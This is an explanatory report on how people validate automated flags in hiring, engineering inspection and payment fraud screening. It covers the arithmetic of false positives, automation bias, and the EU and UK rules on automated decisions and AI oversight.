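# Human review of AI flags in recruitment, engineering inspection and financial fraud screening

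## What does it mean for a person to validate an automated flag?

Human review is the step in an automated process where a person examines the software's result and decides whether to act on it. Employers use it after a program has scored job applications, engineers after software has searched inspection data for defects, and banks after a monitoring system has picked out a payment that looks like fraud. In each setting, the software flags a candidate, a stretch of data or a transaction for attention or action. The person validates the flag by judging whether it is right. How much that judgement can achieve depends a good deal on how many flags are wrong and on whether anyone looks at the cases the software did not flag.

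A recruitment tool may flag candidates by colour. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes one in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report *Recruitment rewired* (2026). The tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

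An engineering flag usually marks a place in a signal. In 2016, software picked out two faint spots in thermal images of a hollow titanium fan blade from a Boeing 777 engine. Inspectors call such a spot an indication, a signal that may or may not come from a real flaw. The inspector attributed these two to camera noise or loose grit inside the blade, and the blade went back into service, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2023) on United Airlines flight 328. The NTSB does not describe the software as AI, but the inspector had the same task as someone reviewing an AI flag.

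The banking example comes from New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme, which handles complaints against banks. Its case note *Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026) concerns a customer named as Isabel, whose $2,000 transaction triggered her bank's fraud detection system. The bank blocked her access. She confirmed the transaction by phone and was told that her access would be restored. Later that day, the bank blocked her card and internet banking again and emailed her to say that an investigation had begun.

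### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Many flags are based on a model's score for each case. The organisation sets a threshold, and the software flags cases that score above or below it. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives a hiring example. Candidates take a personality test, a game-like skills test or a written interview, and the tool turns their performance into an overall "fit" score. Anyone below a minimum pass mark receives a pre-scripted rejection email. The tool ranks everyone else, and managers offer interviews from the top of the list. Fraud models usually work the other way, flagging cases with high scores.

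Wherever the threshold is set, some cases will fall on the wrong side of it. A false positive is a case that the software flags wrongly, and a false negative is one that it should have flagged but did not. "Positive" means only that the software raised a flag. If a red mark means "unsuitable", a good candidate marked red is a false positive. An honest customer's blocked payment and a harmless echo marked as a crack are also false positives.

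Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a system can work as its owner intended and still produce false positives every day. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service described this trade-off in commercial terms in *DRN 6048841*, its decision on a complaint against the bank Kroo. A bank whose systems wrongly flag payments adds friction and annoys its customers, while a bank whose systems miss payments that are not genuine may have to refund them. The ombudsman accepted that Kroo had wrongly flagged the disputed payment, but did not find that the system had malfunctioned or that Kroo had treated the customer unfairly.

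The base rate is the share of all cases that actually have what the software is looking for, such as fraud or a crack. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Recall is the share of real cases that the software flags. People often confuse precision with recall, but software can be very good on one and poor on the other.

### A million payments

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1%. Its model catches 90% of the frauds, which gives 900 correct flags and leaves 100 frauds undetected. The model also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 genuine payments, which adds 9,990 false flags. The analysts have 10,890 flags to review.

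Recall is 90%. Of the 10,890 flags, 900 are correct, so precision is about 8%. At five minutes a flag, one analyst would need about 900 hours, or about 120 working days, to review them all.

The 1% error rate sounds small, but it applies to a group 999 times the size of the group of frauds, and the result is eleven false flags for every correct one. In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of genuine cases that the model wrongly flags, then

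precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

and when b is tiny the second term in the denominator swamps the first. A headline accuracy figure hides this completely. The model is right about 99% of all payments, and a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of them.

The table adds two variations. In the first, the bank raises the threshold, so the model catches 70% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.2% of genuine payments (illustrative figures). In the second, the model stays the same and fraud is ten times rarer.

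| | Correct flags | False flags | Missed frauds | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | 8% | 908 hours |
| Higher threshold | 700 | 1,998 | 300 | 26% | 225 hours |
| Base rate of 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 10 | 0.9% | 841 hours |

The last row is more realistic for some kinds of payment. About 0.01% of card payments in Cyprus were fraudulent in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), which drew on figures from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB). The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) put fraud at about 0.002% of the value of transactions across the European Economic Area. This second figure cannot go directly into the formula, though, because it is a share of value and analysts review individual payments.

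Wickens and colleagues (2007) point out in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that the false alarm rate climbs when hazards are rare and the designer also wants few misses. *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), in the Electric Power Research Institute's EPRI Journal, describes an extreme case. Analysts who inspect the openings in the steel lid of a nuclear reactor go through the equivalent of four miles of ultrasonic data. The indications that deserve a closer look take up about a quarter of an inch, roughly one part in a million. In field trials, AI flagged about 3% of the data on average, equivalent to some 630 feet, so nearly everything it flags at that rate is normal metal.

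That still helps the analyst, who can concentrate on 630 feet instead of four miles. The bank's model is useful in the same way, since fraud is about 80 times as common among the payments it flags as among all payments. A flag with low precision is a poor basis for acting without a check, but it can be a good reason to investigate.

Employers can rarely measure the precision or recall of their red marks directly, because they seldom find out how rejected candidates would have performed. A bank, by contrast, hears about many missed frauds from the customers who lost money, and a laboratory can cut open a suspect blade. In *Key findings*, another chapter of *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. The company can hire only about 1% of the applicants, but nobody knows how many of the 10,000 could have done the job.

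### Three jobs that share the name of review

A reviewer may confirm a flag before anyone acts on it. The fan blade inspector had this job, because the blade could not return to service until he decided what the two spots were. An analyst who examines a payment while the bank holds it has the same job, although holding the payment is itself a kind of action that affects the customer.

In other cases, the organisation acts on the flag first and a person reviews it afterwards, often because somebody has complained. *Frozen accounts and blocked payments*, a guidance page from the Financial Ombudsman Service, covers complaints from people whose provider suspended their account or blocked a payment while it made checks. In recruitment, the ICO found in *Key findings* that many employers had standard procedures for candidates to contest a decision. Review on appeal can reverse a false positive,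 but only if the person objects, and only after they have borne the consequences for a while. The ICO also found that most of the privacy information it reviewed was too general to tell candidates properly how employers were using automated decisions, and candidates who don't know that a score decided the outcome have little reason to appeal.

The remaining job is to search the cases that the software did not flag. Analysts did this for a time at Ringhals, a Swedish nuclear plant whose owner, Vattenfall, used AI in 2025 to screen ultrasonic data before people saw it. According to EPRI Journal, they did not trust the model at first and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and by the second outage the utility relied on the AI from the start. While the analysts were reading everything, they could have found a crack that the AI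 had overlooked, which is impossible for someone who reads only the flagged 3%. Searching everything would lose most of the time that the software saves, so some organisations search a sample instead.

The example of the million payments shows the difference between confirming flags and searching for fraud. If the bank's analysts were perfect, they would clear all 9,990 false flags and uphold all 900 correct ones, raising precision from 8% to 100%. The 100 missed frauds would still go through because they would never reach an analyst.

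If the analysts instead judge 95% of the true flags and 95% of the false flags correctly, the bank stops 855 frauds and still blocks about 500 honest payments. Precision is 63%, much higher than with the model alone, but recall falls from 90% to 85.5% because the analysts release 45 frauds that the model had caught. Confirming flags cannot raise recall above the model's level, however skilled the reviewers are. If analysts rubber-stamp the flags, approving every one without considering whether it is right, precision and recall stay at the model's levels and the review adds 900 hours of work.

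In hiring, the same reviewer may check the scores of some candidates but not others. A manager who interviews only the top of a ranked list can discover that a high score was undeserved, but will never meet the good candidate near the bottom. The manager may click "reject" for each low-ranked candidate and so appear to have reviewed them all. That click can't catch an error unless the manager opens the candidate's file. Whether it counts as meaningful human involvement is a legal question.

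### Which error does the harm

For a job applicant, the damaging error is an undeserved low score. When it published its audits of suppliers of AI recruitment tools, the ICO (2024) warned that unlawfully developed tools could leave jobseekers "unfairly excluded from roles". The employer also loses out, though it may never notice. An undeserved high score usually does less damage, because the candidate still has to pass an interview. Having a reviewer confirm flags suits this problem well, provided the reviewer gives real attention to candidates flagged red.

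In engineering inspection, the main danger is a missed crack. The blade with the two faint spots broke in February 2021, minutes after flight 328 left Denver. The engine caught fire, and falling parts damaged a house and a vehicle, but nobody was hurt. Another United 777 had lost a blade over the Pacific in 2018, also without injuries. Inspections of that blade in 2010 and 2015 had both shown an indication where the crack later grew, and the 2015 record carried the note "paint", according to the NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2021). A passenger on a Southwest Airlines flight died after a fan blade of a different model broke, the Daily Journal reported.

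The imaging process had produced an indication for each United blade before it failed, but a reviewer explained it away both times, turning a correct signal into a false negative. A false positive would have done far less harm, because the procedure in force in 2016 only required ambiguous spots to be repainted and scanned again, or the images to be reviewed by a team.

In payments, the two errors are harder to rank because both hurt someone. The EBA and ECB counted €4.2 billion of fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024, and every missed case adds to such a total. A false flag harms a customer who has done nothing wrong. Isabel asked her bank why it had blocked her and got no response until five days after the transaction, by which time she had lodged a complaint. She told the Banking Ombudsman Scheme that she had been unable to pay for essential living expenses. People whom a bank wrongly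 suspects of money laundering can lose their accounts altogether. Lipson reports in *Locked out*, an investigation for the consumer magazine Which?, that the Financial Ombudsman Service received at least 1,389 complaints about closed current accounts in 2022–23 and upheld a quarter of them. Some of those closures may not have begun with an automated flag, so the figure gives a sense of the harm but doesn't measure the software's performance.

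### Automation bias and its opposite

All the arithmetic above treats the reviewer's judgement as independent of the flag, but a reviewer who sees a red mark already knows how the software classified the case. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result without checking it enough. Parasuraman and Manzey associate it with two kinds of mistake in their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, as when a manager turns down a capable candidate because of a red mark. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when an analyst skips a cracked stretch of metal because the software left it unmarked.

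Complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A busy person may stop checking the software's output even without believing that the software is especially good.

The opposite failure is to reject automated advice that is correct. Researchers call the general neglect of automation "disuse", and false alarms are a common cause. Wickens and colleagues describe a "cry-wolf" effect, in which a high rate of false alarms leads people to ignore the system's advice. The analysts in the million-payments example are prone to this effect because eleven of every twelve flags they receive are false. An analyst who dismissed every flag unread would be right 92% of the time but would stop no fraud.

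A reviewer can avoid both only by learning how often the flags, and the reviewer's own decisions, turn out to be right. The inspector who passed the blade that broke in 2018 had no such information. When he rejected a blade, engineers evaluated it further but never told him whether they had found a crack or a false positive. The NTSB listed this lack of feedback as a contributing cause of the fracture.

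## When does the law require a person to decide?

No general rule in Europe or Britain requires a person to check every automated flag. Data protection law comes closest, because it restricts serious decisions about individuals that no person has meaningfully considered. It can help a rejected job applicant or a customer whose account the bank has frozen, but it does not cover a decision about a cracked fan blade. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose and requires the makers and users of "high-risk" systems to arrange for people to oversee them. A tool may fall under both laws, only one or neither.

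### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging human behaviour on the basis of automated processing alone.

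Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the examples of a lender's website that automatically turns down a loan application and online recruitment "without any human intervention". A hiring tool that emails a rejection to everyone below a pass mark fits the recruitment example closely.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 is a prohibition, which a company can break even if nobody complains, although the wording suggests a right that people have to claim. A company may still automate the decision fully if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions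 must contain suitable safeguards. The rules are stricter for health, ethnicity and other sensitive data.

The contract exception can cover automated shortlisting of job applicants. In guidelines first adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and might need a fully automated sift to produce a shortlist at all. For banks, the more natural exception is legal authorisation, since under recital 71 a law may permit automated decisions for fraud monitoring. A bank whose software freezes accounts without review can therefore be acting lawfully, but it has to be able to name the exception it relies on, and Article 76(5) of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation also requires human intervention in some decisions about customers.

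A company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every score. According to Rijo, the same guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review".

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the rule. CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings without any human intervention. Sterling reports for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that Uber's systems flagged some drivers as taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Uber replied that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently closed an account for suspected fraud without human review. It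 also disputes that computers permanently removed drivers with low ratings, and it plans to appeal.

The case matters to banks because they often handle fraud flags the same way, blocking first and reviewing afterwards. The Dutch authority counted even temporary suspensions as decisions under Article 22, since a driver without an account cannot earn. If the courts agree, an automatic suspension will be a solely automated decision even if a person reviews it promptly afterwards.

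### When the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. One lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

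That argument would have left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, said it had decided nothing. The CJEU instead ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it, and the German court had already expressed serious doubts about whether the national law on credit scoring was good enough to qualify for one.

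The same logic could apply to a company that sells "fit" scores to employers. If an employer rejects nearly everyone below a certain score, the scoring starts to look like the decision, even though a manager clicks "reject" for each candidate. The court has not decided this, because its case concerned a credit agency that controlled its own data. Many recruitment suppliers run a tool on the employer's behalf, which normally leaves the employer responsible for both the score and the rejection, so the employer can hardly argue that the supplier made the decision.

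The court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly". The rate at which final decisions follow the score is useful evidence, but a high rate can mislead, because a careful reviewer would also agree with an excellent model nearly every time. The rate is more informative when compared with the model's precision. In the example of the million payments, only about 8% of the flags were correct, so an analyst who upheld 95% of them could not have been checking them properly.

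### The right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria showed that she was not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the information she got, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained itself adequately, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough. CK went back to court, and the CJEU gave its judgment in the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025.

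The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK needed the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to each of her characteristics, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the result. But the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. One suitable method may be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, for example that a higher income would have led to acceptance.

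The judges tied this right to the right to contest a decision, which is hard to use without knowing the reasons for the decision. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases, as Austrian law had done. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

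Employers and banks that buy a scoring model need to be able to get this information from its supplier. Reviewers need much of it too, because without knowing what produced a red mark, they have little basis for deciding whether to override it.

The right to an explanation of the logic applies to solely automated decisions, so adding a genuine human reviewer can have an awkward side effect: the company may no longer owe the person an explanation under this provision. The person can still ask for a copy of their data. The AI Act partly fills the gap for most of the high-risk uses it lists. Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects them, even if a human made the decision.

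### The UK's rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's behaviour, performance or other characteristics.

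The main change is that UK organisations can generally make solely automated decisions with serious effects, as long as they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. In the EU, such decisions are unlawful unless an exception applies. The UK safeguards require organisations to give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO calls this a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in the legal blog Inside Privacy, 2026).

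Article 22B keeps tighter limits on sensitive data. An organisation that wants to use health or ethnicity data in such a decision needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that makes the decision necessary or permits it. The organisation also cannot justify the processing as a "recognised legitimate interest", a category of pre-approved public-interest purposes that do not require the usual balancing of interests. Ministers can make regulations under Article 22D about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

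For now, the most detailed account of the test is *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to change it. They should understand the system's logic and limitations, and take into account the data behind the decision. They must review every decision before the organisation applies it to the person, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement in its decisions.

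Under this guidance, human involvement can be meaningful when a person confirms each flag before anyone acts on it. Reviewing only appeals does not count, because the decision has already taken effect, although that review may be one of the safeguards the law requires. For example, the ICO regards a bank's decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement if the bank uses a profile to set customers' credit limits automatically and involves a person only when a customer objects. Checking a sample of unflagged cases does not change the legal status of the cases outside the sample.

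The hiring manager who glances at red candidates before rejecting them would also struggle to meet the draft criteria, because the manager has the authority and training but does not consider the candidates' answers. The ICO does accept that human involvement is meaningful when a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. Employers do not always realise whether their own reviews meet the criteria. The law firm Edwin Coe writes that many organisations use AI hiring tools without recognising the duties that come with them.

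In fraud screening, the first question is often whether the flag leads to a significant decision. The ICO says that an automatic freeze on a bank account can be one because of its effect on the customer's finances. A brief hold on a small payment might not be, although the draft advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably tell who will be seriously affected. A simple rule that a person has set in advance may not involve a decision by the system. The ICO's example is a business that accepts only certain payment cards. A bank's fixed daily transfer limit looks similar, but a model that flags a customer's behaviour as suspicious evaluates that customer.

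The guidance was apparently still a draft in mid-November 2026. The ICO opened a consultation on it on 31 March, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still refers to "forthcoming" guidance on AI and automated decisions. The regulator changed its legal form on 30 September, when the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a notice from the culture department (DCMS). The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, under regulations that the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) describes. Until these texts are final, organisations can rely on the wording of Articles 22A to 22D, but the detailed criteria are only the regulator's provisional view.

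### How the AI Act classifies a tool

Under the AI Act, the duties that apply to a system depend first on its intended purpose. The Act divides most of them between the "provider", which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses it. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas.

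The list includes recruitment AI that filters applications or evaluates candidates, so a tool that rates applicants red, amber or green is high-risk.

Credit scoring is on the list too, but the entry excludes AI that detects financial fraud. A model sold both to detect fraud and to judge whether customers are creditworthy still falls within the entry because of its second purpose. The law enforcement entry appears not to cover a bank that monitors payments to meet its own legal obligations to detect money laundering. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet the same obligations. The firm's tool is not high-risk under that entry because the firm is not acting on behalf of the police.

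As a result, fraud screening software that can block a customer's access to their money may be subject to fewer requirements under the AI Act than recruitment software that ranks applicants for an interview. The customer has to rely mainly on data protection and banking law for protection.

Engineering tools are harder to classify because neither route mentions inspection. A system that monitors a machine and shuts it down when it detects a fault may well be a safety component. Annex III also covers safety components used in running critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity, gas and water. Software that helps an analyst read ultrasonic data recorded during a power station outage is less clearly covered, since it is neither part of the reactor nor in control of it. The Act largely leaves the requirements for aircraft to aviation law. Even where an inspection tool is not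 high-risk, professional codes may still allow only a qualified person to interpret its flags.

### Adding a reviewer does not lower the risk class

Meaningful human review can place a decision outside data protection law's restrictions on automated decisions, but it has almost no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission writes in its draft that the intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant", and human involvement does not change what a system is for. A hiring tool that only advises a manager is therefore in the same class as one that rejects candidates by itself.

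Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that have little influence on decisions. A provider can use the exemption for a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for an assessment. The provider itself decides whether the system qualifies. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the task is this limited, so a provider cannot obtain the exemption merely by requiring human review.

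The Commission reads the conditions narrowly. In its draft, it accepts that a program performs a procedural task when it sorts school applications by the grade applied for or flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them. A program goes beyond a procedural task if it ranks the material or labels it "useful" or "less useful". A program that recommends an outcome also goes beyond one, because the recommendation plays "a decisive role" even if a person makes the final decision. A provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into modules that look harmless, because the Commission would assess their combined effect.

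Systems that profile people can never use the exemption. Predicting how well someone will perform at work is a standard case of profiling, so a tool that produces a "fit" score remains high-risk however thoroughly managers review its output. In one of the Commission's examples, even software that checks whether recruiters are departing from the company's past hiring decisions, a use that could otherwise qualify, loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A program that only converts CVs into a common format is much more likely to qualify.

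An inspection tool that falls under the critical infrastructure entry could qualify for the exemption, because it examines metal and does not profile anyone. However, marking suspected cracks is probably too close to an evaluation to qualify. The exemption is not available if the tool is high-risk because of product safety law.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless calls them a strong indication of the Commission's approach and expects national authorities to follow that approach. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026). The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December.

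### What oversight involves

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design should also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

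Article 26 covers the deployer, such as an employer that has bought a hiring tool. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

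The AI Act's oversight duties do not generally require a person to approve each result. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where Article 14 requires confirmation, normally by two people, before anyone acts on a result. An employer could therefore meet the oversight duties while its software rejected some candidates automatically. It would still have to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns how the employer reached each decision. The AI Act requires an overseer who can intervene, but where both laws apply, the GDPR may also require that person to have actually done so.

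### Dates and pending changes

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Employers therefore have about another year before Articles 14 and 26 apply to their hiring tools, but EU and UK data protection rules already apply.

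A separate Commission proposal of November 2025, the Digital Omnibus, would also change Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would set out when fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That could make it considerably easier to justify sifting job applications automatically. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree. In October 2026, Rijo still described the existing Article 22 as the law in force.

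### The same tool in three fields

Suppose a model scores each case, flags those beyond a threshold and passes them to a person for a final decision. The table shows how the law would treat this design in each field.

| Field | Data protection law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Restrictions apply if the review is not meaningful. The EU then requires an exception and the UK requires safeguards. | High-risk. Human review makes no difference, and a tool that profiles candidates cannot be exempt. |
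| Payment fraud | The same rules apply if a block or freeze seriously affects the customer and takes effect before a meaningful review. | Not high-risk under the credit entry if its purpose is to detect financial fraud. |
| Engineering inspection | The restrictions do not apply, because the decision is about equipment. | High-risk mainly if the tool is a safety component of a regulated product or of listed critical infrastructure. |

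## Which hiring decisions are left to the recruiter?

An application usually goes through several automated steps before a recruiter meets the candidate, and software can reject it during most of these steps. Data protection law applies to each of these rejections separately, and a later interview stage does not help candidates whom the software has already rejected.

### From the application form to the interview

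Many employers begin with knock-out questions, which some call "kill questions". These are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country or holds a required qualification. A wrong answer ends the application before any recruiter sees it, but the ICO does not treat this as an automated decision because the software only applies a rule that a person set in advance.

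The wording of the question therefore matters a good deal, because an applicant who misreads it, or whose foreign qualification would have been good enough, has no right to the safeguards for automated decisions. Using software alone to establish such facts brings other risks. In *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, draft guidance now under review, the ICO warns of tools that wrongly classify someone as having no right to work, or that reject candidates whose CVs have gaps because of serious illness.

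The next step is often to compare the CV with the job. Workday, a US company whose software many large employers use to handle applications, offers a tool for this called Candidate Skills Match. The tool extracts skills from the job posting and the application and assesses how well they match. It then gives the employer a result such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The label does not automatically reject an applicant, but it can still end an application if the employer rejects everyone below a certain level or the recruiter never reaches the "low" group.

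The remaining applicants may have to play a game that measures behaviour, complete a personality test, or answer questions from a chatbot or on video. The ICO saw tools that scored written answers and interview transcripts, and others that evaluated the language, tone and content of recorded speech to predict personality. It saw none that used biometric data, for example to detect emotions. Employers mostly used automated tools for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career roles, where applicants may have little on their CVs.

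The tool then turns the results into a fit score. A hiring manager has already chosen which traits it looks for, such as adaptability, and how much each counts. In the ICO's example of a tool with a pass mark, the manager has shaped the score but has not considered any of the people the tool rejects by email.

The manager then interviews the highest scorers and rejects the others above the pass mark by hand, without having considered every application. The ICO classes these rejections as solely automated because clicking "reject" is not meaningful involvement. The rejected candidates had met the required standard and lost only because the manager filled the interview places from the top of the list, so a very small difference in score could have decided the outcome.

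The interview is the only stage where the recruiter clearly makes the decision. The ICO does not consider a decision solely automated when a manager appoints or rejects someone after meeting them face to face.

An employer can use automated tests and still leave the choice to people. In its older draft guidance, the ICO describes an IT company that gives applicants a multiple-choice aptitude test marked by software. In the good-practice version, every applicant also does a group exercise and an interview, both scored by people, and the company treats the test as one factor among several. This is expensive because the company has to interview everyone. In the bad-practice version, the company rejects half the applicants on their test scores alone. Under the draft, this is unlawful unless an exception applies, but the draft predates the UK's new rules, which generally allow it with safeguards.

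### What the ICO found when it asked employers

In 2025, the ICO contacted 37 employers to find out how they used these tools. According to the ICO's *Introduction* to *Recruitment rewired*, its staff searched the web, looked for customers named on the websites of more than ten suppliers, and then checked privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. They held video meetings with 16 employers and corresponded with the other 21. Some employers demonstrated their tools, and the ICO received privacy notices and risk assessments.

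Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making solely automated decisions. It sent each of the 16 its reasons and recommendations, and all of them have agreed to act on the recommendations.

The figure of 16 out of 37 is weak evidence about British employers in general, because the ICO deliberately approached companies that seemed likely to use automation. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that it did not audit or investigate them. It also looked at procedures rather than outcomes, so the study cannot show how many good candidates the tools rejected. The study is useful because it shows a gap between what employers believed about their own hiring and what their evidence showed.

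The employers generally argued that a person was involved because managers had to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand who went forward. But they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In some cases, nobody intervened before a candidate was rejected.

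The ICO considers a manager who only glances at candidates flagged red to have rubber-stamped their rejections, even though the manager is trained and can see every candidate's answers. It therefore treats those rejections as solely automated decisions.

In the same process, a manager may have fully reviewed a successful candidate's score, profile and answers. An employer's description of its process as "human-reviewed" may therefore be accurate for everyone it hired but not for most of the people it rejected.

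In the ICO's example of adequate review, a tool analyses candidates' answers to interview questions and ranks them by suitability. A recruiter then goes through all the scores and profiles, including the answers, and weighs up the tool's recommendations. The recruiter also has other material, such as CVs, and decides whether each candidate should progress. Unlike the user of the tool with the coloured ratings, this recruiter considers every candidate and has something other than the score to go on. The tool is no less automated than the one with the coloured ratings, and both let the user see the candidates' answers.

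Buying the software does not ensure that a recruiter is meaningfully involved in hiring decisions. The ICO noted in its 2024 audits that many suppliers had not designed or marketed their scores for making decisions, but its work with employers suggests that some of them use the scores that way. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

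### Reviewing everyone or providing safeguards

The ICO lets employers choose between having a person meaningfully consider each decision about each candidate and letting the software decide, with the safeguards that UK law requires for automated decisions. It supports using automation to make hiring faster.

If a company receives 10,000 applications and a recruiter spends five minutes on each, the reading alone takes more than 830 hours, or about 110 working days. The company probably bought the tool to avoid this work. Knock-out questions would reduce the number of applications to review, but an employer that still has thousands may find it more realistic to admit that the software is making the decisions.

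According to the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards*, another chapter of the report, the employer then has to provide the safeguards, and a general privacy notice is not enough. The employer should tell candidates how it uses the tool to make decisions and how accurate the tool is, and should give rejected candidates information about the decision in their own case. It need not reveal so much that applicants could game the test.

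Many employers in the study had not properly adopted either option. They believed their managers were meaningfully involved, so they saw no need for the safeguards. One employer used a chatbot to interview candidates, and the resulting score determined who got a face-to-face interview. Its emails told candidates they could ask for human intervention, but it had no method for handling such requests. Another employer's privacy notice linked to an online form for contesting the results of its behavioural games, but the employer never pointed candidates to the notice during recruitment.

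When the ICO asked, employers almost always said that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested decisions. The ICO could not tell why from its evidence. Candidates may have accepted the result, or they may not have known enough to object, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that a tool is accurate.

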